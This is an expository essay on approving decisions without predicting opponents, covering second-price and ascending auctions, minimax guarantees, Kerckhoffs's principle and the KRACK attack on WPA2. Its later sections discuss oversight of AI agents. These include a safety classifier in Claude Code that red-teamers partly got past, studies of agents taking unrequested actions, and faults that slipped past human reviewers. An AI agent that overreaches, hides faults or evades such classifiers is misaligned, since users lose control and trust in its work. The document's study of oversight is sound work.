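A judge can't learn from a debate what a car seller would have accepted if neither debater knows. But the people who set up a sale, a game or a security system can sometimes change the rules or limit the stakes so that the judge can approve a move without knowing how the opponent would respond.

### An auction in which honesty is best

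Suppose a seller auctions a used car by sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. A buyer who values the car at 8,000 euros should bid just above the highest rival bid, if that is less than 8,000, so the buyer and anyone judging the bid have to guess what the rivals will bid.

In a *second-price auction*, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder still wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The table shows what this buyer would gain.

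| Highest rival bid | Gain from bidding 7,500 | Gain from bidding 8,000 | Gain from bidding 8,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 7,800 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 8,300 | 0 | 0 | −300 |
| 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bidding 8,000 is at least as good as the alternatives in every row. The buyer's bid determines only whether they win, and someone else's bid sets the price. Bidding lower can only make the buyer miss the car at a price worth paying, and bidding higher can only make them overpay. Game theorists call such a strategy *dominant*, and they call rules that make honesty dominant *strategy-proof*. To approve a bid, the judge only needs to know what the car is worth to the buyer.

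The seller may earn less because of this simplicity. If the highest rival bid is 3,000 euros, the seller receives 3,000 from a bidder who would have paid 8,000.

The rules also have to hold in practice. A dishonest seller could open the envelopes and invent a rival bid of 7,900 to raise the price. Li (2017) points out in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* that bidders in an online auction may be unable to check that the other bidders exist. Bidders can cheat too. Suppose three of them value the car at 8,000, 7,500 and 6,000 euros. If the first secretly pays the second 500 to stay away, the price falls from 7,500 to 6,000 and both gain. Li's analysis, like most work on auctions, assumes bidders can't make such payments.

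For the judge to approve the bid without predicting the rivals' bids, the car's value to the buyer must also not depend on what the rivals know. If the rivals' mechanics have found a fault in the engine, their low bids are a warning, and an honest bid of 8,000 may be a mistake.

### Rules whose merit is easy to see

People often bid dishonestly in second-price auctions even though it can only hurt them. They do better in an *ascending auction*, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains. The best plan is essentially the same in both auctions: be willing to pay up to 8,000 euros and no more. Li argues that people do better in the ascending auction because this plan is *obviously dominant* there. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where a player could first depart from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of continuing.

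The buyer can decide whether to stay in without considering what the others might do. At a price of 7,000 euros, quitting earns exactly 0, while staying in with a plan to quit at 8,000 earns at least 0. Above 8,000, staying in can't earn more than the 0 the buyer gets by quitting.

Sealed bids fail this test. A bid of 8,500 might win the car for 1,000 euros, while an honest bid of 8,000 might lose and earn nothing. To see that bidding honestly is still better, the buyer has to compare the two bids separately for each possible rival bid, as in the rows of the table. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) also identifies this case-by-case comparison as the difference between the two auctions. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when someone who can't make such comparisons could recognise it as dominant.

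Li tested the idea by having 144 students bid for money prizes in groups of four. If everyone bids honestly, the second-highest bid equals the second-highest value. In the first five rounds, the average gap between the two was $8.04 with sealed bids and $3.19 in the ascending auction. In the next five rounds, the gaps were $4.99 and $1.77. These errors are large, since an honest winner could expect a profit of only about $4.

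In another test, four players divided four money prizes, with a random order of priority. When they took turns picking, 7% of games ended differently from how they would have if everyone had played the dominant strategy. When they submitted ranked lists in advance, 36% did, although the dominant strategy was simply to rank the prizes from largest to smallest. The difference was about as large when Li repeated the test with prizes twelve times as big.

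The ascending auction also showed bidders how many rivals remained, so obviousness may not explain all of the improvement there. Li studied players rather than judges, but a judge who has to work out why an honest list is best must do the same reasoning and would probably make some of the same mistakes.

Few decisions can take such a simple form. Li proves that Top Trading Cycles, a well-known procedure for swapping goods, has no obviously strategy-proof version when three or more people take part. *On the approximation guarantee of obviously strategyproof mechanisms* (2018) notes that one family of obviously strategy-proof auctions gives quite poor solutions to several optimisation problems, compared with what other strategy-proof rules can achieve.

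A fixed price is the simplest everyday example. If a seller will take only 7,500 euros for a car, a buyer who values it at 8,000 should accept, and a judge can confirm this without knowing anything else about the seller. But the seller had to choose that price, and judging that choice still requires predicting buyers. In a war or a cyberattack, nobody can make the enemy follow rules that would make prediction unnecessary.

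### Approving a strategy by its guarantee

In a two-player zero-sum game, a judge can approve a strategy based on its lowest average payoff against any opponent. A computer can often calculate this payoff if the player discloses the whole strategy. The judge can also limit the worst-case loss and let the player choose any strategy within that limit.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player expects the opponent to throw rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%. The table shows the best strategy under different limits.

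| Largest average loss allowed | Best mix of rock, paper and scissors | Average against the expected opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 43%, 23%, 33% | 0.08 |
| 0.33 | 67%, 0%, 33% | 0.27 |
| 1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.4 |

Only the player has to predict the opponent. The judge can approve a move if its average loss stays within the limit even when the player's prediction is wrong. However, a cautious judge gives up most of the winnings available from a weak opponent.

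The guarantee applies to the average over many throws. A player using the safest mix still loses a third of individual throws, so the guarantee may be little comfort to someone who can play only once.

In a negotiation, a judge can't use guaranteed results to rank asking prices above the seller's cost, because a buyer might refuse them all. A seller can still improve the guarantee by finding an alternative. If a dealer has promised in writing to pay 6,500 euros for the car at any time this week, the seller can ask another buyer for 9,000 today without risking less than 6,500. The judge can approve this as safe, but can't tell whether asking for 8,000 would have been better.

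### Designs that the enemy may know

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of the system. Only the key should be secret, and users should be able to change it easily. This is now called *Kerckhoffs's principle*. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. An attacker who knows how the cipher works and tries a trillion keys per second would need about 10^19 years to try them all.

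A judge who applies the principle assumes attackers already know everything except the key, so the judge doesn't have to predict what they will find out. The principle doesn't require designers to publish the system, although publishing it lets outside experts look for flaws. The 80% patrol schedule for the airport terminals follows the same principle, with the guard's location each day as the key.

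A judge who approved only plans that would work even if the enemy had read them would reject some good moves. For example, a surprise attack on an unguarded bridge may succeed only because the enemy doesn't know the plan.

Cryptographers go further by proving that systems are secure. They first state what an attacker can do, such as read, alter and resend messages, and then prove that no attacker with those abilities can, for instance, learn the key. The proof usually assumes that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve. It covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, provided they use only the listed abilities.

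But an attacker can succeed without contradicting the proof. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack on WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a key. In 2005, researchers had proved that this exchange produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with the messages. Others had proved that the encryption is secure as long as the device never uses the same packet number twice with the same key.

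KRACK breaks that condition in four steps:

1. The device receives the third message, installs the key and starts numbering its packets from zero.
2. The attacker blocks the device's acknowledgement, so the router sends the third message again.
3. The device installs the same key again and resets the packet number to zero.
4. The device encrypts new packets with the same sequence of secret numbers it used for earlier ones.

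A simplified example with single digits shows why reusing a secret number is dangerous. Suppose the device encrypts a digit by adding a secret number and keeping only the last digit of the result. If the secret number is 7, a 4 becomes 1 and a 9 becomes 6. An attacker who sees the 1 and knows that the original digit was 4 can work out the secret number. If the device uses 7 again, the attacker can turn the 6 back into 9.

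The attack didn't reveal the key, so the proof about the four messages was still correct. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that researchers had examined the exchange and the encryption separately, but apparently nobody had looked closely at how they worked together. Some products had a further flaw. For example, phones running Android 6 could be tricked into installing a key made entirely of zeros.

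*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later studied the parts together, using the first model detailed enough to detect KRACK. This was difficult because the specification is more than 3,000 pages long and its parts interact in subtle ways. A judge who relies on a security proof doesn't have to predict attackers, but does have to check that the proof describes the real system. That can also be hard, but defenders can at least inspect their own system, unlike an attacker's plans.

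### Limiting what a bad move can cost

A judge who can't tell whether a move is good may still be able to limit the damage. Suppose a company lets an AI purchasing agent spend up to 200 euros per order and 1,000 euros a month. However badly the agent bargains, it can't spend more than 1,000 euros a month, but the company also misses any good deal that costs more than 200 euros.

A spending limit caps only what an agent spends. An agent that tells a supplier the company's maximum budget may cost the company far more in later negotiations than the limit allows it to spend. Losses can also add up across agents. If 50 agents each have a monthly limit of 1,000 euros and one supplier finds a trick that works on all of them, the company could lose 50,000 euros in a month.

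Another approach is to start with a step that the player can reverse or whose failure the player could tolerate, such as ordering 10 items from a supplier before ordering 1,000. This works well if the supplier treats both orders alike. But a dishonest supplier who expects a larger order has a reason to make the first delivery perfect. In war, a small trial attack may warn the enemy. A small step limits the first loss, but if the opponent knows it is a trial, its success is weak evidence about the next step.

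A judge can also check the facts that a plan relies on, as a military staff checks fuel and travel times. Anthropic has built some such checks into Claude Code, its AI programming agent. For example, a program checks whether the destination is public or private before the agent uploads code, and checks what would be lost before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work.

Claude Code used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), this changed on 14 August 2026 for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions. A separate AI classifier reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still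 recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

A stricter alternative is a *sandbox*, which isolates the agent's tools so they can't do serious damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

### Does a human approver add anything?

An approver who can't distinguish good plans from bad ones will reject both at the same rate, which delays the good plans without making the approved ones any safer. Human approval is therefore useful only if the approver can recognise some of the bad plans.

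Anthropic's tests suggest that people often fail to reject clearly dangerous commands. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a programming study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

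This was a company's test of its own product, and the testers were working in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than on a real project. The 89% figure also doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed attacks to get past the classifier, which still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it.

Approval worked better in a simulation reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as publicly announcing that the user was travelling. The 34 participants whose approval was required for every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary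 ones.

These participants had a plain description of each action and knew what the user had asked for, so they didn't have to predict anyone's response. A judge of strategic moves often lacks this advantage. The sessions were also short, which left less time for attention to fade.

Yan also tested whether people could make these decisions in advance. Another 35 participants set a rule for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule determined whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask first or could never act. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. This group blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions, by about 20 percentage points, than the group that reviewed each action individually. Yan recruited some of this group after the initial random assignment,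 so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Checking an agent's finished work is harder. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a fault the automatic tests didn't catch. The participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but these groups had only seven and six people. In 34 of the 43 cases where the fault remained, the participant rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

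In 65 of the 71 cases, they tried to check by doing something beyond running the required tests, but in only 35 did a targeted check produce evidence that could reveal the fault. One program, for example, ignored refunds when it calculated a customer's balance. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

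The programming tasks had no opponent, so one well-chosen test could expose the fault. Someone approving a price offer or an attack has no equivalent test for how the other side will respond. Showing an agent's work more clearly may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a redesigned display of an agent's steps and assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

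*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while the agents are working, because some mistakes are serious or irreversible and reviewing the output doesn't reliably catch them. But asking people to approve every step produces the long series of requests that wore down Anthropic's testers. A company could require human approval only for the few steps that nobody can undo.

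An approver who can't rate a move can still decide how much to risk. In the earlier convoy example, the staff estimated that an ambush could destroy up to 20 of the 60 trucks on the northern road and up to 30 on the southern one. The commander may not know where the enemy is waiting but know that the army needs at least 35 trucks next week. If the staff's estimates are right, the commander can reject the southern road and approve the northern one.
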